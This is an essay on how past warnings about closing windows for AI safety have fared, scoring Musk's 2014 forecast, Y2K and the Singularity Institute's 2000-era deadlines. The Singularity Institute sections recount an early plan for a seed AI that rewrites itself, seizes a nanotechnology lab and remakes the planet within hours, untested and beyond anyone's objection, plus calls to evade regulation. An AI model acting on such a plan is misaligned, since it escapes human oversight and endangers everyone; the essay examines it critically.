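# Past warnings that time was running out for AI safety, and how they fared

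## What it means to say the window is closing

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. Since about 2000, researchers have repeatedly warned that little time remains to do this work, and campaigners, companies and governments have added their own warnings. They usually describe the time left as a window that will soon close. Some also give a deadline, as when the AI company Anthropic said in October 2024 that governments had eighteen months to act.

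Two terms come up in nearly all of these warnings. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, though experts disagree about the exact threshold. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, counted OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them in March 2025, but newer models have long since surpassed both.

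A *window claim* is a statement that some action on AI safety is possible now and will soon be impossible or much harder. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know who must act, what they must do, what will end their chance to do it, by when, and how sure the speaker is. Speakers often leave some of this out. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, warns that "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". The action is for state officials to set up a framework of rules for frontier AI. What would end their chance is less clear, though the report draws a parallel with the early internet, whose weaknesses became hard to fix as the network grew. Bommasani and colleagues give no date. They say only that the opportunity "may not" last, and add that they are uncertain whether the people who foresee the most extreme risks are right. That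 is honest, but it means no later event could show the warning to be false.

Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure that Congress must start work on a law for testing frontier models by the end of 2027, because a later law would come after the systems it is meant to govern. A reader could check this claim in 2028. The percentage matters as much as the date. Someone who is 30 per cent sure of a deadline will be wrong more often than right, but may still be giving excellent advice if the harm is large enough.

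### How a chance ends

The window closes most simply when the dangerous technology arrives. A rule that developers must test a model before release does nothing about a model already released. This makes it risky to wait for clear evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world will probably last until the change is upon us, and that by then only the crudest responses will be left.

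A chance can also end because a rival gets there first. If a group wants a careful project to build AGI before a careless one does, its chance ends when a careless project finishes. The same holds for a protective technology that has to come before a destructive one. The chance for competitors to reach an agreement can end this way too. Two countries have reason to exchange promises of restraint while neither knows which will lead, but once one is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain. Claims of this kind are hard for outsiders to check because they depend on how far the rival has got, and the speaker is often in the race.

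Institutions and industries may become too fixed to change. Bommasani and colleagues' main example is the internet. Its first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. A 1976 survey article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and a growing number of academics were pressing for better security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers kept handling incidents one at a time. By 2002 the network had grown from a defence project into a commercial network, and commercial providers, private network operators and owners of intellectual property had a stake in it. The flaws were, in the report's phrase, "locked in". The early fix may never have been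 as easy as it now looks, because the complexity of existing operating systems already made security very difficult to achieve, according to the 1976 article.

Finally, public attention may fade. The Morris worm made the newspapers, and a court convicted its author, but the structural weaknesses remained. Unlike the other causes, a loss of attention can be reversed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei reported that many policymakers had become more willing to act. He credited this to recent evidence of AI's power and risks, above all what Claude Mythos Preview had shown about the threat frontier models pose to computer security. Amodei is not a neutral observer, since he is chief executive of Anthropic, which built that model, and he was promoting a legislative proposal at the time. Still, anyone who says the public will lose interest for good has to explain why the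 next accident would not revive it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out a theory behind the hardening of institutions in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Early in the technology's life, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive.

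Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Decades later everybody could see the damage, but change was hard because whole economies depended on the car. Collingridge called the early problem the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn". *Position Paper: If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI regulation, quotes his short version: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

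Technologies become harder to change as they come to depend on one another, because altering one then means altering many. Constituencies with an interest in a technology's continuing also form around it and obstruct control, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) draws further causes from Collingridge's books that later writers tend to overlook. Competition leads firms and nations to race along one path and stop exploring others. Experts defend the commitments their jobs depend on. Very large systems, such as nuclear power stations, are slow to change when a mistake is discovered, because they need long lead times, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. An AI industry that runs on giant data centres has several of these features.

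Taken strictly, the dilemma leaves no window, because people go straight from not knowing enough to being unable to act. Anyone who announces a window must then be wrong about either how much we know or whether we can still act. Croy's main objection is that foresight comes by degrees. Nobody could forecast much about the car in 1908, but forecasters in 1990 could say a good deal about the electric car because they had the earlier car to learn from. If knowledge grows gradually while change gradually becomes harder, there may be a period of years in which people know enough to choose a sensible measure and can still carry it out. People who say there is a window are claiming that such a period exists and that we are in it. Critics can argue that nobody yet knows what to do (Amodei invokes the dilemma to explain his own caution in 2023 and 2024) or that the chance has already gone.

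Acting early also carries risk, because bad rules, like bad technologies, can become hard to change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": acting too soon may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave societies exposed to harm.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep their options open and prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, though he admitted that flexibility usually costs more. Croy replied that in the early days nobody can work out how much more. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because no one knew there would be any to monitor. This is a fair objection to Collingridge's rule as a complete method. It is a weaker objection to the modest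 version that Croy himself ends up with, in which at least some of the options under development should be easy to reverse. Someone who half believes a deadline can apply that version by starting with the measures that will be easy to undo if the deadline proves false.

### The danger date and the last useful date

Warnings about time often run two different dates together. The *danger date* is the date by which a harmful capability or event is expected. The *last useful date* is the latest date at which a measure can be started and still take effect before the danger date. One follows from the other:

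last useful date = danger date − the time the measure needs

Suppose a danger is due in 2030 and the law to address it takes three years to draft, pass and put into force. Work on the law would have to start by 2027. Three years is reasonable for the United States, since Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act.

A window claim can therefore be right even if nothing bad has happened. If Congress has not begun by January 2028, a law that takes three years can no longer arrive before 2031, though there may be no disaster in sight and people may be mocking whoever named 2027. The claim can also be wrong even if the danger is real. Congress might pass an emergency law within months of a frightening accident, in which case the measure never needed three years. Or the danger might arrive in 2036, in which case the chance stayed open until 2033 and the warning was premature. Lead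 in petrol is a historical example. The harm was real and the car was thoroughly entrenched, but governments still got the lead out, slowly and at a cost. Anyone who had said the chance would be gone for good within a few years of 1908 would have been wrong.

The formula treats the time a measure needs as fixed, and Collingridge's argument suggests that it grows. Say that the law takes three years if work starts at the beginning of 2026, and that each year of delay adds six months, because the industry has more money and more allies by then. Work that starts *x* years into 2026 then finishes 3 + 0.5*x* years later, and it must finish by the start of 2030, four years on:

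*x* + 3 + 0.5*x* ≤ 4, so *x* ≤ ⅔

The last useful date moves from the start of 2027 back to the end of August 2026. The six months are invented, but any increase in the time needed would also make the date earlier.

Adding staff will not always shorten the work. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord used the term "serial depth" for tasks whose stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He was unsure how many years of head start AI risk research needed for this reason, and noted that the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

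A bigger complication is that nobody knows the danger date. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median year is 2030, the danger date in the example above, but the 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gives a 28 per cent chance that such AI arrives during the present US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. On his figures, a three-year law begun in January 2026 would have had a 28 per cent chance of coming too late. For one begun in January 2027, the supposed deadline, the chance would be close to even. A last useful date worked out from a median is therefore a poor guide to when to start.

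The same reasoning can also justify slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan, write, sell and publish it and for readers to take it up. He gives transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation dramatically, about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep roughly 80 per cent of the value it would have if time were no concern.

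Mistakes in either direction do harm. A missed deadline may be impossible to undo, since no later law will bring back an AI system that has escaped human control. False deadlines do harm less visibly, by drawing money and careers into work that people could have done better later, with more knowledge of the problem. Ord guessed in 2014 that specific research on a distant risk might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done nearer the time. False deadlines also discourage slow work that would have been worthwhile. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he now counts the book among the best things he has done.

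Naming a year can also damage credibility. Ord observes that most people treat the named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many news outlets reported Kokotajlo's scenario as a firm prediction.

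## How to score a past warning

In November 2014 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX and an investor in the AI company DeepMind, wrote that "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", and added "10 years at most". Those limits ran out in November 2019 and November 2024. It is tempting to file the comment under false alarms and move on, but a verdict reached that quickly may rest on things Musk never wrote. A fairer one takes five steps:

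1. Find the original wording.
2. Decide whether it is a forecast, a target date or a call to act.
3. Write down the date, and what would count as the window having closed, before looking at what happened.
4. Score the danger and the window separately.
5. Give a verdict: premature, borne out, averted or unscorable.

### Finding the original words

Musk was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that the website Edge dated 14 November 2014. Lanier argued that the mythology around AI does more harm than the technology. Edge's page lists eighteen other people's replies but not Musk's. According to Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, his comment disappeared within minutes, but a reader had already taken a screenshot. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he had written it, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence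 in 5 Years*, but he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder, John Brockman.

The surviving copies differ slightly. The one in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong forum discussion, opens with the pace of progress in "artificial intelligence". The one in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" instead, and an extra sentence in which Musk calls himself "normally super pro technology". Both copies exclude narrow AI, meaning AI built for a single kind of task, and give the same two time limits. A scorer can safely use the words the copies share.

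The headlines are much less reliable. Business Insider's was "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years". Others were TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* and Bustle's *Elon Musk writes that killer robots are coming by 2019*. Musk's text has no robots in it and no killing, and all three headlines leave out the ten years. Anyone who scored the headlines would have declared him wrong in 2019, five years early. Quotations taken from critics need the same care, because a critic has a reason to pick the version that is easiest to refute. (Vivid headlines also affect which warnings people remember at all, a bias that a later section takes up.)

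### Forecast, target or call to act

A forecast fails if the event it predicts does not happen. A target date should be scored differently, because when one passes we learn that a project was late or its founder too hopeful, but not much about when the technology will arrive. For example, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion who said he was developing such a system wrote that his team believed it could reach "trans-sapient performance by 2018".

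A warning can call for immediate action without predicting that AGI is near. A few days after Musk's comment, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). MIRI wanted more work on AI safety immediately because the problem looked hard enough to need several decades of preparation, but it denied that AGI was likely in the next decade or two. A scorer who marked this warning wrong in 2024 because AGI had not arrived would be judging MIRI on a forecast it had explicitly rejected.

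Musk's comment is a forecast. He thought people should be worried, but he proposed no measures and described no project of his own. He did not write the comment for publication, so it is weaker evidence of his considered opinion than a signed article would be.

### Fixing the date and the condition

A scorer should use the date the speaker gave. Musk gave two deadlines, and his warning should be judged by the later one. Some years later, a commenter returned to the LessWrong discussion and wrote, "The prediction was wrong, happily!" Another reader correctly pointed out that the "10 years at most" had not yet passed. If a warning says only "soon", or gives no date, as with the California report, a scorer who supplies a year makes the result depend on that choice.

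The condition is harder to fix. "Something seriously dangerous happening" has at least three readings:

- A catastrophe would occur.
- A system capable of serious harm would exist, whether or not it did any.
- There would be a risk of serious harm, which might come to nothing.

Musk's wording is ambiguous. "Happening" suggests an event, but something can be seriously dangerous without hurting anyone. "Risk" fits the weakest reading, but "at most" is hard to square with it, because it is odd to set a latest date for something that may never occur. The first reading is probably the most natural, and headline writers exaggerated it.

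The usual mistake is to loosen the condition once the result is known. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion proposed a very loose one. He would have counted Musk's prediction as true if narrow AI helped black-market chemists invent new drugs, if bots eliminated a tenth of all jobs, or if programs learned to solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. But Musk had excluded narrow AI. If it does count, the condition was already met when he gave his warning in 2014, and we can't use it to judge whether he foresaw anything. MIRI's post mentions trading algorithms that had by then nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital, faster than any human could react. A hostile scorer can also cheat by making the condition stricter, for example by requiring killer robots.

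Someone scoring an old warning usually knows the outcome before starting, which can bias the score. One remedy is to check how people understood the wording before the outcome was known, so the early part of a discussion like LessWrong's is worth reading. Another is to ask whether one would accept the same condition if it gave the opposite result.

### Scoring the danger and the window separately

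On the danger alone, Musk's comment gets three different scores.

| What Musk meant | By November 2019 | By November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe would occur | Wrong about the inner limit | Wrong |
| A system capable of serious harm would exist | Wrong about the inner limit | Probably wrong, depending on the threshold |
| There would be a risk | No outcome could refute it | No outcome could refute it |

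The middle row is the most arguable. By late 2024 chatbots could attempt almost any task involving text, so "narrow AI" no longer described the field. Whether they were capable of serious harm depends on what counts as serious. If helping a swindler write better emails is enough, Musk was right. If the threshold is something like the threat to computer security that Amodei described in June 2026, the model Amodei cited as evidence appeared more than a year after Musk's outer limit. The higher threshold is closer to what Musk had in mind, because he went on to write about "digital superintelligences" escaping into the internet. (The discussion of Anthropic's deadline covers when developers first reported dangerous capabilities.) By that threshold, his ten-year forecast was still wrong, but only by a year or two, which is a much smaller miss than the first row suggests.

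Many experts would have agreed with the weakest reading in 2014. MIRI's post cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates for human-level AI were a 10 per cent chance by 2024, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. The median expert therefore already gave it a one in ten chance by Musk's outer limit, and an event with those odds usually does not happen. Musk seems to have meant something stronger, since he claimed that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had "no idea" how fast the field was moving. But he gave no probability, so we can't tell how much stronger. MIRI shared his worry, but its post put later dates on human-level AI than the surveyed scientists did. It also denied that progress in AI was exponential, whereas Musk had called it close to exponential.

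None of this bears on a window for action, because Musk did not describe one. He doubted whether the leading companies could control what they were building, but he did not say that anyone would lose the chance to act, or when. A scorer who subtracted a few years from 2024 to get Musk's last useful date would be inventing that date.

MIRI, by contrast, put the greatest risks several decades away but thought preparation would also take several decades. For illustration, if the danger date were 2050 and preparation took thirty years, work would have had to begin by 2020. An uneventful 2024 is evidence against Musk's danger date on the stronger readings, but it is hardly evidence on whether 2014 was a good time to start preparing.

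Musk has since made a forecast that does imply a window. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026), he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten. If people lose control, they presumably also lose the ability to impose safety measures, so the window would close by about July 2036. A scorer can still do the third step properly for this forecast by writing down now what "no longer in control" would look like.

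### Choosing a verdict

The verdicts apply to window claims. A claim was premature if its date passed while the action was still possible with similar difficulty. To show this, the scorer has to find someone who took the action after the deadline, or good evidence that someone could have. The absence of a disaster is not enough. A claim is borne out if the action had become impossible or much harder by the stated date, which the scorer also has to judge from evidence about the action rather than from the news.

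A claim that time is running out is unscorable if it gives no date, or no checkable condition for when the window to act has closed. Musk's comment is unscorable in this sense on all three readings, because it doesn't mention a window. His forecast of danger still failed on the most natural reading, but the comment should not count as an example of someone wrongly declaring that it would soon be too late to act.

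The last verdict, "averted", applies to a claim that did not come true because people acted on the warning. It is the easiest verdict to abuse, because anyone whose deadline passes without incident can say the warning worked, but the deadline would also have passed without incident if the danger had never been real.

### What "averted" has to show

The standard example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900 and either stop or produce errors. The timing of the danger was certain to the second. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs beforehand, an estimated $100 billion in the United States alone. Some Medicare payments were still delayed, some credit card companies double-billed customers, a spy satellite was degraded and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, but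 there was no serious disruption anywhere.

The people who had organised the repairs took credit for the outcome. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), concluded that the crisis had been averted and that the spending had been necessary. The director of the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) said much the same. Yet the Center conceded in its final report that the full extent of the threat "will never be known", because the repairs removed it. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, who had called the scare exaggerated in 1999, pointed out that officials who backed a full repair programme ran little risk, because they could always attribute the absence of trouble to its success. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, advocates did cite the lack of breakdowns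 as evidence that the money had been well spent.

To earn the verdict, a defender of the warning needs better evidence than the absence of harm. People must have acted because of the warning and before the date. They should be able to point to faults they found that would have caused the harm. Most importantly, people who did not act should have fared worse, unless there is a good explanation of why they did not fare worse.

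Y2K passes easily on action and does fairly well on faults. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* cites code reviews and preparedness exercises as ample evidence that the effects would otherwise have been much worse. Under Quiggin's retrospective *Y2K*, a software engineer recalled finding problems that would have affected laboratories testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland, where a stoppage would have left urgent tests undone and perishable samples waiting. These are recollections by people who did the work, but they are specific.

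The evidence on devices, by contrast, suggests that most of the danger from them never existed. Much of the fear had concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999 the projected failure rate was 2 to 3 per cent. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 brought the projection down to 0.001 per cent, which is at least two thousand times lower. Repairs cannot explain much of that drop if, as Quiggin argues, nobody could fix most such chips without scrapping the equipment around them.

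The dispute gets difficult when we compare those who prepared with those who did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and British advisers told travellers to stay away over the new year. Italy had no significant trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had made no preparations. The Cooperation Center's index of national spending, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, runs from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, yet the Center reported that no significant differences in outcome were yet apparent.

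Defenders answer that the late starters benefited from everyone else's work. The Conversation notes that software patches went out worldwide. The Cooperation Center reports that automated tools cut the cost of repairs from $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies later. The Senate committee adds that laggards did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and that some turned their clocks back. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, also said many people abroad were too embarrassed to admit to failures.

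Quiggin answers most of this. He argues that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that somebody had to check, shared knowledge could not have saved the countries that did not check them. Countries with older computers should have suffered more, not less. He also asks why Australia did not wait for others to develop the tools, if waiting was safe. He is less convincing on the evidence from 1999. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would come that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin found no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so his best estimate was that none would fail in 2000, even without more repairs. But many organisations had already repaired their critical systems by then, so the defenders would also expect a quiet 1999.

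The dispute becomes easier if we judge the deadline as well as the danger. The warning was that systems had to be repaired before 1 January 2000. For most systems this looks premature, because people could have fixed faults as they appeared. The American council that ran the national effort reported that over 70 per cent of companies had met Y2K glitches before the new year, almost all without the public noticing. For a smaller group of systems, such as large payment runs and medical laboratories, even a short failure could have done real harm, so "averted" is a reasonable verdict. Quiggin himself accepts that such systems needed fixing in advance. We still don't know how much of the money went to each group. Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits, and he thinks the argument will never be resolved.

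The same defence fails for Musk, because nobody has identified a system that was on course to cause a catastrophe or a measure that stopped it. Both would have to exist for his warning to have alarmed people into making AI safe by 2024.

### Scoring the sceptics

People who dismiss a warning often make a forecast of their own, which should be scored the same way. In 2018 the futurist Byron Reese assessed Musk's comment in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, an article for the magazine Entrepreneur. He quoted the ten-year limit but tested only the five-year one. He took Musk to mean AGI, which he described as an AI as smart and creative as a person. He said the kind of technology seen in films was "a century or more away".

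Reese was right that no such machine was about to appear in 2019. His forecast covers a century, so it cannot be confirmed before 2118, but it will be proved wrong if someone builds the machine sooner.

His reasons are easier to check now. He wrote that his airline's telephone system could hardly tell an "A" from an "H" or an "8", and that this was "where we really are". AI models now hold spoken conversations and write working software, so eight years later his example no longer shows how far AI has to go. He also observed that scientists had spent decades trying to model the 302 neurons of a nematode worm without success. That may be a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy a brain, but recent progress in AI did not come from copying brains. His conclusion could still be correct, but he would need other reasons for it.

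## The Singularity Institute's deadlines, 2000 to 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2014 was asking for decades of preparation, began with a deadline ten years away. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At the time, they wanted to build a superhuman AI themselves. The "Singularity" was the moment when people would create an intelligence greater than their own. Yudkowsky had explained why this had to happen quickly in *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January 2000, when he was twenty.

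### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of a different technology. By nanotechnology he meant machines that could assemble things atom by atom, including weapons and more machines, an idea that Eric Drexler had popularised in *Engines of Creation*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nanotechnology would probably arrive around 2010, and powerful organisations would rush to turn it into weapons.
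2. War would probably follow. Yudkowsky thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack them. He expected most people to die and saw a significant chance that nobody would survive.
3. People could not live with this danger for ever. They would either destroy themselves or create better minds, and only a superhuman mind would have the power to prevent the catastrophe.
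4. AI was the quickest way to create one. Uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, would not come until about 2040 and would be harder to speed up.
5. Somebody therefore had to build a *seed AI*, a program able to improve itself until it exceeds human intelligence, before nanotechnology arrived. The target was 2010, and 2005 would be better.

Yudkowsky took the years from estimates of when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020, about ten years after nanotechnology, unless someone accelerated AI, which he thought feasible because it was easy to invest in. Because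 the danger date was 2010 and the project needed most of a decade, it had to start at about the time he published to finish by then.

He did not claim that the project would probably finish on time. The year 2010 was "not the most likely date", he wrote, but "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play". He thought it "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would both develop at a more relaxed rate. If being late means extinction, it is reasonable to prepare for the early case. Elsewhere in the same document, though, he wrote that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005.

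The weakest step is the one from the technology to the catastrophe, and Yudkowsky was candid about it. He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what each stage would make possible, or how long the software would take to write. He also found it hard to picture how the world would descend into war. Those facts would determine how long people had between the first crude nanomachines and a war that could kill everyone.

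He also planned for losing the race. He suggested designing survival stations in space, so that some people would outlive a nanotechnological war. He wanted someone to design a cruder seed AI in advance, ready to run on the very powerful computers that nanotechnology should make possible. As long as intelligence survived somewhere in the solar system, he expected someone to build an AI eventually. So missing the deadline would have put most living people at risk, but the species might still have had another chance.

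### How a target became a forecast

At first Yudkowsky distinguished between the dates he expected and the dates he wanted. In September 1999, someone on a mailing list asked him where his date of 2020 came from. He answered in *Re: Singularity?* (1999) that AI researchers would need that long if he was not running things, but that he would *like* to have it done by 2005. A month later, in *The next 100 months* (1999), he posted a "hoped-for timeline" in which a seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the message announcing his plan, he said that even the 2010 target depended on getting started soon.

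A year later the distinction was less clear. Jim Fehlinger, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays, remarked that the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001) that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". By January 2001, then, he expected the Singularity around 2008.

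He gave several reasons for the change. He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand. He argued that neurons are so slow that the brain has to use enormous numbers of them in parallel to do work that a fast chip could do one step at a time. Nanotechnology had also moved faster than he expected. Finally, he had begun to ask how soon he would need to do something to get it done before the Singularity. That is a sensible question for planning, but it gives a cautious early date rather than the most likely one.

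| When Yudkowsky wrote | Year for AI | What kind of date it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2021 | Calculation from hardware trends |
| September 1999 | 2020 | Forecast for AI without his help |
| September 1999 | 2005 | Wish |
| October 1999 | 2008 | Hoped-for timetable |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| January 2001 | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Forecast |

The 1996 calculation comes from an early version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Others who shared his hopes were more relaxed. The *Singularitarian FAQ*, written for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, gives predictions ranging from the present to about 2030, and the nearest fall between 2005 and 2010.

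Two more statements from 2001 often appear in arguments about this record without their qualifications. Yudkowsky guessed that the Institute's final AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes those words as an example of a failed prediction in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), but he leaves out what follows, where Yudkowsky calls the date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. In a 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky also wrote that the Institute would like to "finish up in 2008 or so". Just before that, he had said that he did not "project" a date for the Singularity at all. His target date was 2005, which he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year.

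During 2001, Yudkowsky used 2008 both as a target and as a rough forecast. His forecast had moved suspiciously close to the year by which he argued he had to finish. His technical reasons may have been sincere, but someone who believes humanity will die unless a project is finished by 2010 has a strong motive to conclude that it can be.

Someone on the mailing list questioned the claim, asking where the design, the funding and the staff were. Yudkowsky replied, as a message from Samantha Atkins (2001) records, that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to do it. He had not yet written down the design, raised the money or hired the engineers, and he said that all of this takes time.

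### Scoring the deadline

The forecast of nanotechnology failed. In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", three years before the date he believed Drexler was giving. Nobody had built the machines he feared by 2010, or by 2020, the far end of his 95 per cent range. Nor can anyone claim that people averted the danger. Someone defending the forecast on those grounds would have to meet the same standard as for Y2K, by naming a nanoweapon that was in development and the people who stopped it.

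His forecast of AI failed too. No AI had improved itself past human intelligence by 2010, by 2020, or by the end of 2025, the year he had told Fehlinger he could rely on. In 2001 the Institute began developing a programming language, Flare, to help build its AI, but cancelled it in 2003. Yudkowsky had also expected to need much less computing power than other people thought, but as Garfinkel points out, enormous amounts of computing power and data have been central to recent progress. The 2020 date, which Yudkowsky gave for researchers working without him, was much less wrong than the 2008 date, which relied on his own insight.

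Lack of money partly excuses the missed target. *The Plan to Singularity* asked for about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years, and Yudkowsky warned that the first one or two developers might not be enough to finish by 2010. Nobody gave him a hundred million dollars a year, so we can't say what he would have built with it. But lack of money doesn't excuse his claim to Fehlinger that 2025 was safely beyond the Singularity, because he didn't make that claim conditional on funding.

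The window claim was that people had until about 2010 to build a superhuman AI, because after that nanotechnology would probably make it too late. This was premature, since people could still try to build one in 2011, and companies have since spent far more on the attempt than the Institute ever hoped to raise. Nanotechnological weapons still do not exist in October 2026. If the project takes ten years, starting in October 2016 would have been early enough, so the deadline was at least sixteen years later than Yudkowsky thought.

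### A deadline for the wrong action

This deadline could have led to much worse than wasted effort, because meeting it would have meant building an AI that Yudkowsky later considered unsafe.

He thought the threat from nanotechnology was so great that people could not be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". He wanted to start an AI industry built around an open-source design, so that AI would develop as fast as the early Web had. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose AI regulation, and to evade it if it passed. Once the seed AI exceeded human intelligence, it would decide for itself what to do next.

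Yudkowsky's timetable of October 1999 left little time to check anything. At nine in the morning the AI begins rewriting itself, which is visible only on a screen in one room at the Institute. At ten it takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. By two in the afternoon the Singularity has happened all over the planet, with "No time to panic." The timetable includes no test of whether the AI has good aims, and no one outside the Institute gets a chance to object.

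This made sense if a superhuman AI would naturally be good, and Yudkowsky believed something like that at the time. By December 2004 he had changed his mind, and he wrote in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004) that he had been wrong earlier in his life about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

A simple inequality shows what changed. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology kills everyone if people wait, and *a* the chance that a hurried AI kills everyone. If survival is all that matters and a successful AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology, then hurrying is better only if

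*a* < *n*

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought the risk from nanoweapons was high and the risk from AI was low. He projected that without intervention, nanoweapons would destroy the world, so almost any seed AI seemed worth the gamble. But the weapons did not arrive, and the risk from them in the decade he was worried about was close to zero. By 2022 he considered misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, almost certain to kill everyone. If he is right, he misjudged both risks in 2000, and a team that met his deadline would have caused the extinction he wanted to prevent. If he is now too pessimistic about AI, the hurry was still unjustified, because the risk from AI only had to exceed the very small risk from nanoweapons.

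The plan did little damage, mainly because nobody carried it out. The Institute declared large parts of it obsolete within weeks of its founding and decided that a small private team might be enough. It also began working on safety early. According to the wiki timeline, its tax filings described its purpose as creating a "Friendly" AI, and in 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document on how to give a self-improving machine goals that stay compatible with human interests.

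### From building AI to warning against it

The change of direction took several years. According to the timeline, Yudkowsky realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He still hoped to build the AI himself, but more carefully. According to Garfinkel, as late as 2005 he described a theory that might allow a very small team of brilliant people at the Institute to do it.

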